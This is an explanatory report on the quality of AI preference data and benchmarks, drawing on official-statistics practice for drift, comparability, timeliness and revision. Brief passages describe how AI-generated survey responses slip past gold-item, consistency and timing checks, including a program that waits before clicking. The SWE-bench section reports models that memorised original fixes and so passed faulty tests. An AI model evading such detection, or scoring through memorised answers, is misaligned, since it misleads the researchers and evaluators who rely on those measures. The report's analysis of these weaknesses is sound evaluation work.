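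According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector of AI responses made no mistakes in a trial on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Prolific also paid for the study and employs two of its authors. The political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. The trial used five known AI systems, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the detector would work against one built to evade it.

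*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher figures. Between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people who took them in person. Some of those who failed online may have been distracted humans, who are rarer in a supervised room, but distraction seems unlikely to explain a rate of 41 per cent. The two studies used different tests, so the true rate remains uncertain. Both found large differences between platforms, so the source of the annotators is one of the most useful facts in an audit.

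These studies concern surveys open to a platform's members. A vendor that interviews its contractors probably has fewer fake people and more real ones who use a chatbot while they work. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use of language models at nearly a third in text-heavy crowdwork.

### Fieldwork checks and their gaps

Survey organisations have long had to deal with careless respondents and interviewers who invent interviews, and their checks apply to labelling with little change.

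A pretest tries out the task on a few people before the main collection, often while they explain their answers aloud. It is good at exposing instructions that everyone misreads, but it is much too small to reveal most effects of layout. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 51.6 and 59.0 per cent in Kern and colleagues' experiment, a developer would need about 700 independent labels for each design. If each annotator gives 50 labels, and those labels have a correlation of 0.02 with one another, each design needs about 1,400 labels from 28 people.

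Known-answer items, which developers call gold items, are questions whose answers the organiser has already settled. Annotators may have to pass a set of them before starting, or may meet them unannounced during the work. With ten pairs and a pass mark of eight, someone who clicks at random has only a 5 per cent chance of passing. But if a careful annotator gets 84 per cent of the pairs right, about one careful annotator in five will fail. Easier items avoid this but test only whether annotators are paying attention. On questions of taste, annotators lose marks for disagreeing with the person who wrote the key. Gold items are also little use for detecting answers produced by AI. When the Prolific team gave its survey to three chatbots, the chatbots outscored the human respondents on nearly every measure.

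Timing records will reveal an annotator who judges two long essays in three seconds, but they are little help in finding ordinary mistakes. In the emissions experiment, annotators spent an average of 55 seconds on both the tables they got right and those they got wrong, and total time had almost no correlation with accuracy. After adjusting for other differences between annotators, the researchers did find that slower ones were somewhat more accurate. Timing records can also miss automated responses, because a program can wait before it clicks.

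In a re-interview, a statistics office asks some respondents the same questions again, partly to confirm that the first interview took place and partly to measure how much the answers vary. A common measure of this variation is the index of inconsistency, which is the share of answers that changed divided by the share that would change by chance. It equals 1 − κ, where κ is the kappa between the two rounds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed 32 per cent of their preferences after three days. If each side wins about half the time, 50 per cent would change by chance, so the index is 64 per cent. The US Census Bureau treats an index above 50 per cent as high. Re-interviews, like other repeated items, do not detect errors that people make the same way both times.

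Together, these checks can distinguish some kinds of misconduct. Someone who clicks at random will get about half the gold items right and contradict about half of their own earlier choices. Someone who always picks the worse reply will be perfectly consistent but get nearly every gold item wrong. Someone who copies a chatbot's choices will probably pass both checks, and the timing check too if they wait long enough before answering. To catch that person, a vendor would have to watch them work or include some items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong.

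None of the checks can detect a representation error, because they cover only the people who did the work. A pool of annotators could score perfectly on every check and still include nobody over 70. To detect such a gap, an auditor needs to know how many people in each group the vendor invited, how many started, how many finished, and how many the vendor removed.

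## Coherence, comparability and drift

Suppose a developer pays a vendor for two batches of comparisons between a long answer and a short one. Annotators prefer the longer answer 52 per cent of the time in March and 61 per cent of the time in September. Coherence concerns whether the developer can merge the batches and train one reward model on both, while comparability concerns whether the nine-point difference reflects people's tastes or only the way the vendor collected each batch. Drift can undermine both, because the label "better" may have started to measure something else between March and September.

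Statistical offices have encountered drift in their own machine learning. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (Puts, Salgado and Daas, 2024) cites a 2021 scheme that lists drift under coherence and comparability, and human annotation of training data under accuracy. This division doesn't fully fit preference data, because the annotation itself can drift.

### "Helpful" and "harmless" in four datasets

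Public datasets use similar words for rather different judgments.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | What the words meant | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-harmless data | Two replies, with separate conversations for helpfulness and harm | The workers' own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful" | Eight-point scale, reduced to a choice |
| Safe RLHF | Two replies, once for helpfulness and once for safety | Safety means no risk in any of 14 listed categories of harm | A separate choice for each quality |
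| HelpSteer2 | Single replies, and later pairs | Helpfulness under written guidelines; no rating for harm | Five-point ratings, and −3 to 3 for pairs |
| PluriHarms | A prompt with no reply | Harm according to the annotator's own values | 0 to 100 |

(HelpSteer2 also has a rating called "coherence", which concerns how clear a reply is and has nothing to do with the statisticians' term.)

If a user asks for a bomb recipe and the model declines, PluriHarms would probably give the exchange a high harm score, because its annotators rated the request. In Anthropic's data, annotators would probably choose the refusal as the less harmful reply. A developer who merged the two files by matching columns called "harm" would be training on contradictory examples. Rescaling every score to run from 0 to 100 would not fix this, because the scores would still measure different things.

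Anthropic's researchers tested how well helpfulness and harmlessness labels can substitute for each other. Their 2022 paper on the helpful-harmless data reports that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing would be right about half the time, so these models must have learned a pattern that the other data reverses. In the helpful conversations, raters tend to prefer a reply that does what the user asks, whereas in the harmful ones they tend to reject it. Models trained on a mixture performed adequately on both, presumably because the prompt usually shows which standard applies.

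When two merged datasets label the same kind of request differently, the prompt doesn't show which dataset's instructions apply. For questions about the maximum dose of a medicine, for example, 80 per cent of annotators in dataset A might prefer a full answer to a refusal, but only 20 per cent in dataset B, because their instructions differ. If A supplies three-quarters of the merged rows, the full answer wins 65 per cent of the comparisons. If B supplies three-quarters, it wins 35 per cent. The reward model would then favour answering or refusing depending on which project had the budget to label more rows. To prevent this, the developer can record the source of every row and have both groups of annotators label a shared set of pairs before merging.

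Different definitions of a good answer may also explain some of the apparent labelling errors in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, where a separate reward model's scores often conflicted with the labels.

A single dataset can have this problem too, especially if it covers several countries. Psychologists say that a question has measurement invariance if it works the same way in every group that answers it. Questions that use the word "helpful" may not have it. To check, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning analysis, which matches people from two groups who answer alike on most of a test and looks for items on which they still differ. An auditor could match French and Brazilian annotators in this way, then ask some of them to explain how they read the pairs on which they still disagree. If the two groups hold different values, the developer might want to train for each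 separately. If they read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

### One model with two scores

Comparability can fail even when no annotator is involved. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, and a program calculates the score. But a language model can't play without a harness, the software that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers between moves.

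ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, uses two harnesses for OpenAI's models. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter and 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

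*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, gives a fuller breakdown for the previous version. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it moves.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, differ in both reasoning effort and harness. With effort held equal, the gap between harnesses is 35.9 points at the maximum setting and 45.1 at the high setting. Going from medium to maximum effort adds 24 points on the Standard harness and almost nothing on the adapter, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the adapter run still scored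 96.7 per cent with reasoning switched off.

Constantin also traces a comparison that spread widely after the launch, including on The Next Web, which published the article. It set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7, so the gap on the same harness was 55 points, not 92. That is still a very large improvement, but Sol would also have gained from the setup behind Astra's higher score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how retained reasoning and compressed conversations raised Sol's results.

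Mixing setups can reverse a trend. From September to November, Astra's best score rose by 7.6 points on the Standard harness and by 0.1 on the adapter, where it was already near the maximum. Comparing the September Standard score with the November adapter score would show a gain of 37.3 points, while the opposite pairing would show a loss of 29.6.

Both scores are legitimate. The standard one suits a comparison of models with equal tools, and the adapted one is closer to what a customer could get by using OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize labelled both scores when it published them, as a statistics office would, and the problems began when other people repeated the scores without the labels. Human preference tests have similar settings, such as reply length limits and screen layout, and a win rate reported without them is just as easy to misread.

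### Votes on models that never changed

Judgments can drift even when the setup stays the same. There may be changes in the items, the raters, the instructions, the standard each rater applies, or public opinion. In most preference data, several of these change at once.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, held one of them nearly constant by selecting votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, such as dated releases and models with published weights. They took 1,260,967 such votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, from the public log of Arena, where voters don't know which models wrote the replies and can mark both as bad.

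Visitors became harsher over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

The site-wide figures did not show that visitors had become harsher. Visitors marked both replies as bad in 19.4 per cent of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024. The share barely changed because the replies had also improved, which roughly cancelled out the effect of harsher judging. An average model from August 2024 would probably score about 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023.

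Harder prompts appear to explain only part of the rise. Chen and colleagues had no prompt texts, but adjusting for features recorded in the log, such as language and difficulty, reduced the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. On easy, one-turn English prompts it was 1.30. They also followed voters by internet address, though a household or an office can share one. The share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same address, and by 2.30 when the same address judged the same pair of models again more than a month later. So individual standards seem to have risen, and the change can't come only from new people replacing old ones.

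Visitors who arrived later were also more likely to reject both replies on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. This is the closest the study comes to evidence of a change in public opinion, since newcomers may have picked up higher expectations from AI they used elsewhere. But they may also have been different from the enthusiasts who came first, and the log can't be used to separate the two explanations.

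A changing pool can move results by itself. Given how much HUMAINE's rankings varied with age, a vendor that recruited more students in September than in March could alter a ranking even if nobody had changed their mind.

### Choices drift less than ratings

Chen and colleagues conclude that people's standard rose while their ranking of the models held steady. The ranking did hold steady in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. It was less steady in 2023. In the first months, when votes were few, that share fell as far as 9.4 points below its starting level, and it never fully recovered.

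Still, the difference between the two kinds of judgment is large, plausibly because someone choosing between two replies has both on the screen, while someone deciding whether a reply is acceptable has to compare it with a standard in their head. Drift is therefore likely to be a bigger problem for harm ratings, thumbs-down clicks and scores out of five than for choices between A and B. A developer who pools acceptability labels from several years is probably mixing several standards.

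But choices can drift too. If some of the stronger models wrote long answers and others wrote short ones, a growing taste for long answers could leave the average flat, because the models' gains and losses would cancel out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure could hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

They also tried to remove the drift. For each of 18 models with enough votes, they estimated the monthly change in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. If rejections of one model rise by 6 points in four months while rejections of the other fixed models rise by 5.6, only the remaining 0.4 points might be specific to that model. The correction works whatever the cause of the drift, so it is useful to an auditor but poor evidence that the voters were responsible.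 It would also have removed a rise caused by prompts becoming harder for every model.

Removing drift is sometimes a mistake. If people have come to expect more of AI, a measure of current satisfaction ought to fall. Chen and colleagues suggest publishing two figures, one that holds the standard fixed and one that uses the current standard, much as statistical offices publish GDP at both constant and current prices.

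### Criteria that change during grading

A grader's standard can also shift within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that turns written criteria and thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. The practitioners graded names and other entities that a language model had extracted from tweets.

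Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns. One participant twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Such grades would have scored well on a check of repeat consistency, even though they no longer recorded what the participant thought.

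Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out those criteria partly by grading. The researchers doubt that more time would resolve this, because the criteria depended on the outputs people happened to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes similar changes, in which people added criteria on formatting and readability after seeing some outputs. It also raises the question of whether these people had discovered what they cared about or were reacting to the quirks of one batch. One way to find out would be to try the new criteria on output from a different model.

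Thousands of annotators with a rulebook have less freedom to change their minds than nine engineers setting their own criteria for one task. The engineers' situation is closer to the first weeks of a labelling contract, when buyer and vendor are still refining the goals. A sensible precaution is to grade a pilot batch, settle the criteria, and then grade the same batch again from scratch. If many grades change, and more than ordinary inconsistency would explain, the pilot labels don't belong in the final dataset.

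### When the instructions change

Changes to the task are easier to trace because they have dates. Arena added its "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, five days after the public log begins, so Chen and colleagues started their analysis in May. Programmers edited the voting page another 56 times before the end of the log. The rise in harsh votes also appears within the periods between edits, but estimates of its size range from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on how finely the researchers divided the periods.

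Sometimes only the supplier knows when a change happened. De Boom and Reusens (2023), who work at Flanders' statistics office, warn colleagues in *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics* that a field in an outside supplier's data may be a model's prediction, and that the supplier may update the model without telling them. Preference data has the same weakness wherever an AI model supplies the judgments. If a developer uses a hosted model under a name without a version date, the model may change while the judgments are being collected.

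A change in a developer's rules can change the concept that a label measures. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance. Any developer that rewrites its rules this way has to work out which of its old labels still measure what it wants. Labels that recorded annotators' own tastes never depended on the Model Spec, and OpenAI may have re-rated or dropped older labels.

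Some labels clearly remain valid after the rulebook changes. If an annotator marked a reply down for getting a date wrong, a new style policy makes no difference. But a label that depended on a withdrawn style rule now records compliance with a rule that nobody applies. The hard cases are those where one reply followed the user's exact words and the other served the user's evident purpose. A rulebook organised around human intent might reverse some of these labels, and nobody can tell how many without rating the replies again.

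The developer could have one group of annotators rate a random sample of old pairs under the new rules. A second group should rate the same pairs under the old rules at the same time, since some labels would change anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people changed about 32 per cent of their own choices after three days. Suppose the second group's ratings differ from the original labels at that rate, and the first group's differ on 40 per cent of pairs. The new rules would then account for roughly 8 percentage points of the difference.

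### How statistics offices handle a change of method

The second group in that test is a small version of a parallel run, in which a statistical office operates the old and new methods side by side. Before the United States introduced a redesigned labour force survey in January 1994, it tried the new questionnaire on a separate sample of about 12,000 households for 18 months. The first results suggested that the redesign would raise the measured unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, but later analysis put the effect much lower. Even a long and expensive parallel run can misjudge the size of a break, so a developer with a few hundred re-rated pairs should treat its estimate as rough.

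Offices also try to avoid unnecessary breaks. Article 12 of the European Union's regulation requires "uniform standards" and "harmonised methods". Much of the uniformity comes from standard classifications such as NACE, the common list European offices use to assign businesses to industries. When the list changes, statisticians publish a table matching the new categories to the old ones, and may code some businesses under both versions to estimate how the totals will shift.

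Preference data has no common list of this kind. Developers couldn't easily agree on a definition of "helpful", but they could agree on narrower labels, such as whether a reply follows the request, gets its facts right or creates a risk of harm. Safe RLHF takes a step in this direction by collecting separate judgments. Two datasets could then be coherent on factual accuracy, for example, even if their overall preferences were not.

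When a statistical office cannot avoid a break in a series, it marks the break. Eurostat puts the letter "b" beside the figure where the break occurs, so that nobody treats the series as continuous. In a preference dataset, each row could record the date and the version of the instructions, the annotation interface and any AI judge. Recording these details during collection takes almost no effort, but reconstructing them afterwards may be impossible.

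### An anchor-item test

Marking breaks doesn't help with gradual drift, such as the rise in harsh votes on Arena. To detect that, a developer needs anchor items, which are pairs of replies that annotators rate again at intervals under the same instructions. Arena's fixed models are only partial anchors, because they generate new answers to new prompts.

Suppose the figures at the start of this section, 52 per cent in March and 61 per cent in September, come from anchor items. The auditor wants to know whether chance alone could explain the rise. With n independent ratings in each round, the usual test is:

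z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and p is their average, 0.565. By convention, statisticians regard a z above 1.96 as unlikely to be due to chance.

| Ratings in each round | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.050 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 0.035 | 2.6 |

The same nine-point change is inconclusive with 200 ratings per round and fairly convincing with 400. Even with 400, the test would miss the change about a quarter of the time if the true shares were 52 and 61 per cent. The developer would need about 470 ratings per round to reduce that to a fifth. The test also assumes that the ratings are independent. If ten people each supplied 40 ratings per round, and labels from one person had the correlation of 0.02 used earlier, z would fall from 2.6 to 1.9.

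Having the same people rate the same items again makes the test more sensitive, because their fixed differences in taste cancel out. Only the answers that changed then matter:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of ratings that switched to the longer answer and c the number that switched away from it. With 200 repeated ratings, a rise from 52 to 61 per cent means b exceeds c by 18. If people change 32 per cent of their answers, 64 ratings switch, 41 towards the longer answer and 23 away from it, and z is 18/8, or 2.25. The result is now significant with 200 ratings instead of 400. The gain depends on how consistently people answer. If their second answers were unrelated to their first, about 99 ratings would switch and z would be back to 1.8.

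Repeated ratings from the same people can't reveal a change in who does the labelling, so the developer should also give the anchors to newly recruited annotators. If the long-serving annotators still choose the longer answer 52 per cent of the time in September and the new recruits choose it 70 per cent of the time, the change is in who is recruited rather than in individual tastes. If both groups now choose it 61 per cent of the time, something they share has probably changed, such as their exposure to chatbots that write long answers.

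The anchors should look like ordinary work, because annotators who recognise them may repeat their old answers. They should also appear in shuffled positions, because neighbouring items affect ratings. The developer should decide in advance which habits to test, because a developer who tests twenty, including length, bullet points and flattery, can expect about one to exceed the 1.96 threshold by chance.

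## Timeliness, ageing data and documented revision

An anchor-item test compares judgments from different months, so it only works if the developer has recorded when people made them. The dates also show how old the judgments were when someone used them. Age is a particular problem for preference data because training on the data changes the model whose replies people judged.

### The dates an audit needs

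Eurostat's *ESS Guidelines for the Implementation of the ESS Quality and Performance Indicators* (2014) give formulas for timeliness and punctuality, both in calendar days:

time lag = release date − last day of the reference period

punctuality = actual delivery date − scheduled delivery date

A monthly unemployment rate has one reference period. A preference label has two relevant dates, because the model wrote the replies on one day and an annotator judged them on another. The release date is also a poor end point, since a developer uses the data when training starts and may never release them. Suppose a batch has this history:

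| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The model writes the replies | 2 March |
| Annotators rate them | 9 to 20 March |
| The vendor delivers the batch, due on 24 March | 27 March |
| The developer starts training on it | 1 June |
| The developer releases the data to the public | 1 September |

The vendor delivered the batch three days late and seven days after the last rating. A contract would track these figures, and they look fine, but when training starts, the newest judgments are 73 days old and the replies are 91 days old. A researcher who downloads the file on its release day gets judgments at least 165 days old.

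Lateness matters most when it is uneven. If the vendor's Hindi-speaking annotators finish last and the developer starts training on schedule, the training data will contain too little Hindi. An auditor should therefore ask which records arrived late as well as how many.

An auditor of an evaluation dataset needs to know when the questions and answers became public and when each tested model's training data end. A model whose training data end before publication can't have learned the answers from the published test, although it may have seen the material the test was built from.

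### Why preference data age

Suppose the replies from 2 March are between 50 and 300 words long, and annotators usually prefer the longer one. The reward model learns to give longer replies higher scores, and training then pushes the language model towards replies of 800 words. No annotator has compared an 800-word reply with a 400-word one, so the reward model's scores for these replies extend a pattern far beyond the evidence, and people may find the new replies tedious.

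The labels in this example are still accurate. The annotators did prefer 200 words to 100, and they might well do so again. But the data don't cover cases that have appeared since they were collected, so they are useless to someone who works only with those newer cases.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this mismatch among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends continued data collection as the remedy. Meta did this for Llama 2, gathering new comparisons from the latest version of the model before each round of training.

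*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) tests a remedy that needs no new labels. After each round of training, the researchers sampled replies from the updated language model and adapted the reward model to them. The language model improved faster than it did with a fixed reward model. But nobody rated the new replies, so the method depends on the old preferences still applying to them. It could help a reward model recognise a factual mistake in an unfamiliar style of writing, but it cannot teach the reward model that an 800-word reply is too long.

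### Experiments with fresh and old data

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on improving chat models that are already in use, has some of the most direct evidence on how preference data ages. Its developers added preference data in batches, trained a new reward model at each stage, and tested the models on batches they had not been trained on. A reward model whose data ended on 18 November 2024 scored 0.619 and 0.546 on newer data. These appear to be shares of pairs judged correctly, in which case the second is barely better than chance. Adding a new batch to the training data consistently improved results on that batch.

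The new data barely improved results on earlier batches, but didn't worsen them. The paper infers that each batch has its own pattern of preferences. On this evidence, a developer has no reason to discard old comparisons, but good reason to supplement them with new ones.

The result doesn't show what changed between batches. The replies came from newer models, but the judgments may have drifted too. Simulations can separate these causes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeats the cycle of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and training against it, with a much larger reward model in place of the annotators. The simulated annotator's standards stay the same, so any ageing in such an experiment must come from the replies.

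Other experiments compare a model's own replies with replies from a different model. They test whether a mismatch between the data and the model matters, but they don't directly compare fresh and old data, since another model's replies may be new. *InCo-DPO* (2025) scored replies with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. Mistral-Base, a model with little training beyond predicting text, learned more from pairs written by Qwen2.5 than from its own. The paper attributes this to the Qwen replies' much higher scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been trained to follow instructions, the other model's replies worked less well than their own.

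*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also found that a model's own replies don't always make the best training data, and concluded that mismatch between the data and the model isn't the only influence on the result and may not be the main one. So preference data has no standard shelf life. A rule requiring developers to discard comparisons after six months would sometimes make a model worse.

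A better check is to measure ageing directly, by collecting, say, 500 fresh comparisons between the current model's replies and testing the existing reward model on them. Suppose the reward model picks the preferred reply in 72 per cent of 500 held-out pairs from the original collection but only 64 per cent of the fresh ones. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors (assuming independent labels), too large to attribute to chance. Ageing may still not be the cause, because as a model improves, its replies may become harder to tell apart, and people will agree less about which is better. The developer should therefore have two people rate each fresh pair, and suspect ageing only if the reward model's accuracy has fallen by more than the agreement between annotators would predict.

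### How tests wear out

The items in a test stay fixed while the models taking it change. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that the few remaining points reflect luck and faulty answer keys as much as ability. This can happen in one setup before another, as it did with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Statistics offices have a similar problem with price indices, whose weights describe what people used to buy. Offices typically update the weights for an index's base year every five years, according to Eurostat, but a test of language models can become saturated much sooner.

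Tests can also leak if their answers are on the public web, because developers may collect the answers with other web data and train on them, often without meaning to. AI researchers call this contamination.

SWE-bench Verified has both problems. It consists of 500 programming tasks taken from public code projects. A model gets the description of a real bug and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check the model's repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and examines whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

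To look for leakage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Each model could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. A second AI model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer.

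This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. Other evidence suggests that it did raise them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the information given. In one, the hidden tests depended on a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software might have introduced it. Leakage is especially hard to notice in such cases, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that an equally skilled model that hasn't seen the fix would fail.

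### Revision in a statistics office

Statistics offices expect to revise their first figures. Eurostat's general policy, adopted in 2023, describes revision as a normal part of producing statistics and distinguishes three kinds. The last column of the table gives a suggested equivalent for preference data.

| Kind of revision | Usual cause in statistics | Equivalent in a preference dataset |
|---|---|---|
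| Routine | More source data arrive | The developer adds late or repeated ratings |
| Major, announced in advance | A new census, definition or classification | Annotators re-rate pairs under new instructions |
| Unscheduled | Someone finds an error | A program has swapped the chosen and rejected replies |

A separate Eurostat policy, adopted in 2014 and revised in 2020, sets deadlines for correcting errors. Staff correct significant errors by the next regular release, provided they have the right data, and all others within 30 working days. Significant errors include those in headline figures and in data that move financial markets. If a press release had a wrong headline figure, staff contact everyone who received it and publish a new version marked "revised".

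Offices also keep the old figures, which they call vintages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Vintage Data Information* offers tables of every American payroll employment figure published since the first estimate for May 2003, with the size of each change and comments on unusual ones. The Census Bureau's *CPS Dataset Revision Archive Footnotes* (2026) provides an even closer model for a dataset owner. On 11 March 2026, the bureau released a corrected file of individual records from its January labour force survey. It kept the original available because the government had already published unemployment figures based on it, so anyone can still reproduce those figures.

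### The payroll figures

The American payroll survey shows how a revision schedule works. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025), the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 121,000 businesses and government agencies each month how many people they employ. It publishes a first estimate after 10 to 16 days of collection. In 2024, an average of 60.4 per cent of participating employers had replied by then. The share rose to 89 per cent by the second estimate, a month later, and 90.9 per cent by the third. Once a year, the bureau also adjusts the survey to a nearly complete count from tax records, a step it calls benchmarking.

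Two averages summarise the revisions. If P is an earlier estimate, L a later one and n the number of months:

mean revision = Σ(L − P) / n

mean absolute revision = Σ|L − P| / n

The mean revision is positive if early figures tend to be too low and negative if they tend to be too high. The mean absolute revision gives the typical size of a revision in either direction. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures on US job growth for June to September 2012, the changes between the first and third estimates were −35,000, +18,000, +96,000 and +18,000. The mean revision is about +24,000 and the mean absolute revision about 42,000. Four months are far too few for a real assessment, and Eurostat recommends at least 30. The Congressional Research Service reports that since 2003 the mean revision has been +9,000 and the mean absolute revision 51,000.

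A mean revision other than zero doesn't prove bias, because it may be due to chance. In a table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the final benchmark revisions for 2016 to 2025 average −172,000, and eight of the ten are negative, meaning that employment had been overestimated. But the revisions vary so much, from +506,000 to −861,000, that the average is only about 1.4 standard errors below zero. Ten annual figures are too few to show whether the estimates are biased, and Eurostat advises against using its revision measure for annual estimates at all.

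On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025) made unusually large revisions, cutting estimated job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June, a total of 258,000 jobs. The bureau attributed the changes to late reports and recalculated seasonal adjustments. Nearly half of the revision came from government employment, mostly in state and local education, and the Congressional Research Service notes that government employers often report late. nteract's *The Jobs Report Has a Second Draft*, a website that charts the official data, gives the third estimate for June as −13,000, which is 160,000 below the first estimate, or about three times the usual revision.

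The revision does not show that the first estimate was worthless, because monthly job growth is a small difference between two very large totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it is about 136,000 or more, and June's original 147,000 barely passed that mark. Rankings of AI models have the same weakness, since small errors in two models' scores can be large relative to the gap between them.

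### Revision and independence

President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, on the day of the August release. He accused her of manipulating the figures but offered no evidence (Mutikani, 2026). William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in 2019, called the dismissal "groundless" and a dangerous precedent (Fortune, 2025). In *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning*, Horrigan (2025), an economist who trained at the bureau, defended it against the administration's charges but thought it could improve its data collection and reporting.

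Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, the chief economist of the conservative Heritage Foundation, to take over. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names EJ Antoni to Lead Bureau of Labor Statistics* (2025) describes him as a vocal critic of the bureau's data and revisions. The Senate eventually confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, to the post by 51 votes to 47 in August 2026.

Statistical officials who can lose their jobs over an unwelcome correction may delay or soften the next one. The European Union's regulation tries to prevent this through a principle of professional independence, which covers an office's choice of methods and the timing and content of everything it publishes.

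In this case the bureau kept publishing bad news. In February 2026, it lowered its count of jobs in March 2025 by 862,000, and its estimate of job growth for the whole of 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000, according to Reuters (2026). It had announced the timing of this revision in the August release, before anyone knew the result. A published timetable gives an office some protection, because people would notice if the revision did not appear.

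AI developers seldom have either protection. Suppose an employee discovers in the week before a launch that correcting a test would lower the new model's score. The employee reports to people who want the launch to go well, and outsiders don't expect a correction, so they wouldn't notice if none appeared. A developer could copy the bureau by naming a date each year on which it will publish corrections to its datasets or report that there are none.

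### When the answer key is wrong

Outsiders and developers have found serious faults in several well-known tests. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) rechecked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the exam's chemistry and biology answers against published research.

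| Test | What reviewers checked | Share with faults | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 questions | About 6.5% overall, but 57% in virology | The team released its rechecked questions as a separate test, MMLU-Redux |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that a model often failed | 59.4% | OpenAI stopped reporting scores in February 2026 and recommended another test |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Chemistry and biology questions without images | About 29% by FutureHouse's estimate, about 18% in a later review by the exam's makers | The makers started a version that they update over time |

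These rates are not comparable, because the reviewers chose their items differently. OpenAI checked only tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. The 59.4 per cent is therefore 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500, and the true share is higher if any unchecked tasks are also faulty.

Filtering a test for questions that models fail concentrates the faulty ones. Suppose a test-maker starts with 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong answer keys, and keeps only those where current models disagree with the key. If the models answer 90 per cent of the 970 sound questions correctly, 97 of these remain. All 30 faulty questions probably remain too, since a model that gives the right answer disagrees with the key. Filtering alone has then raised the error rate from 3 per cent to 24 per cent. Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions in this way, which may explain part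 of its high error rate.

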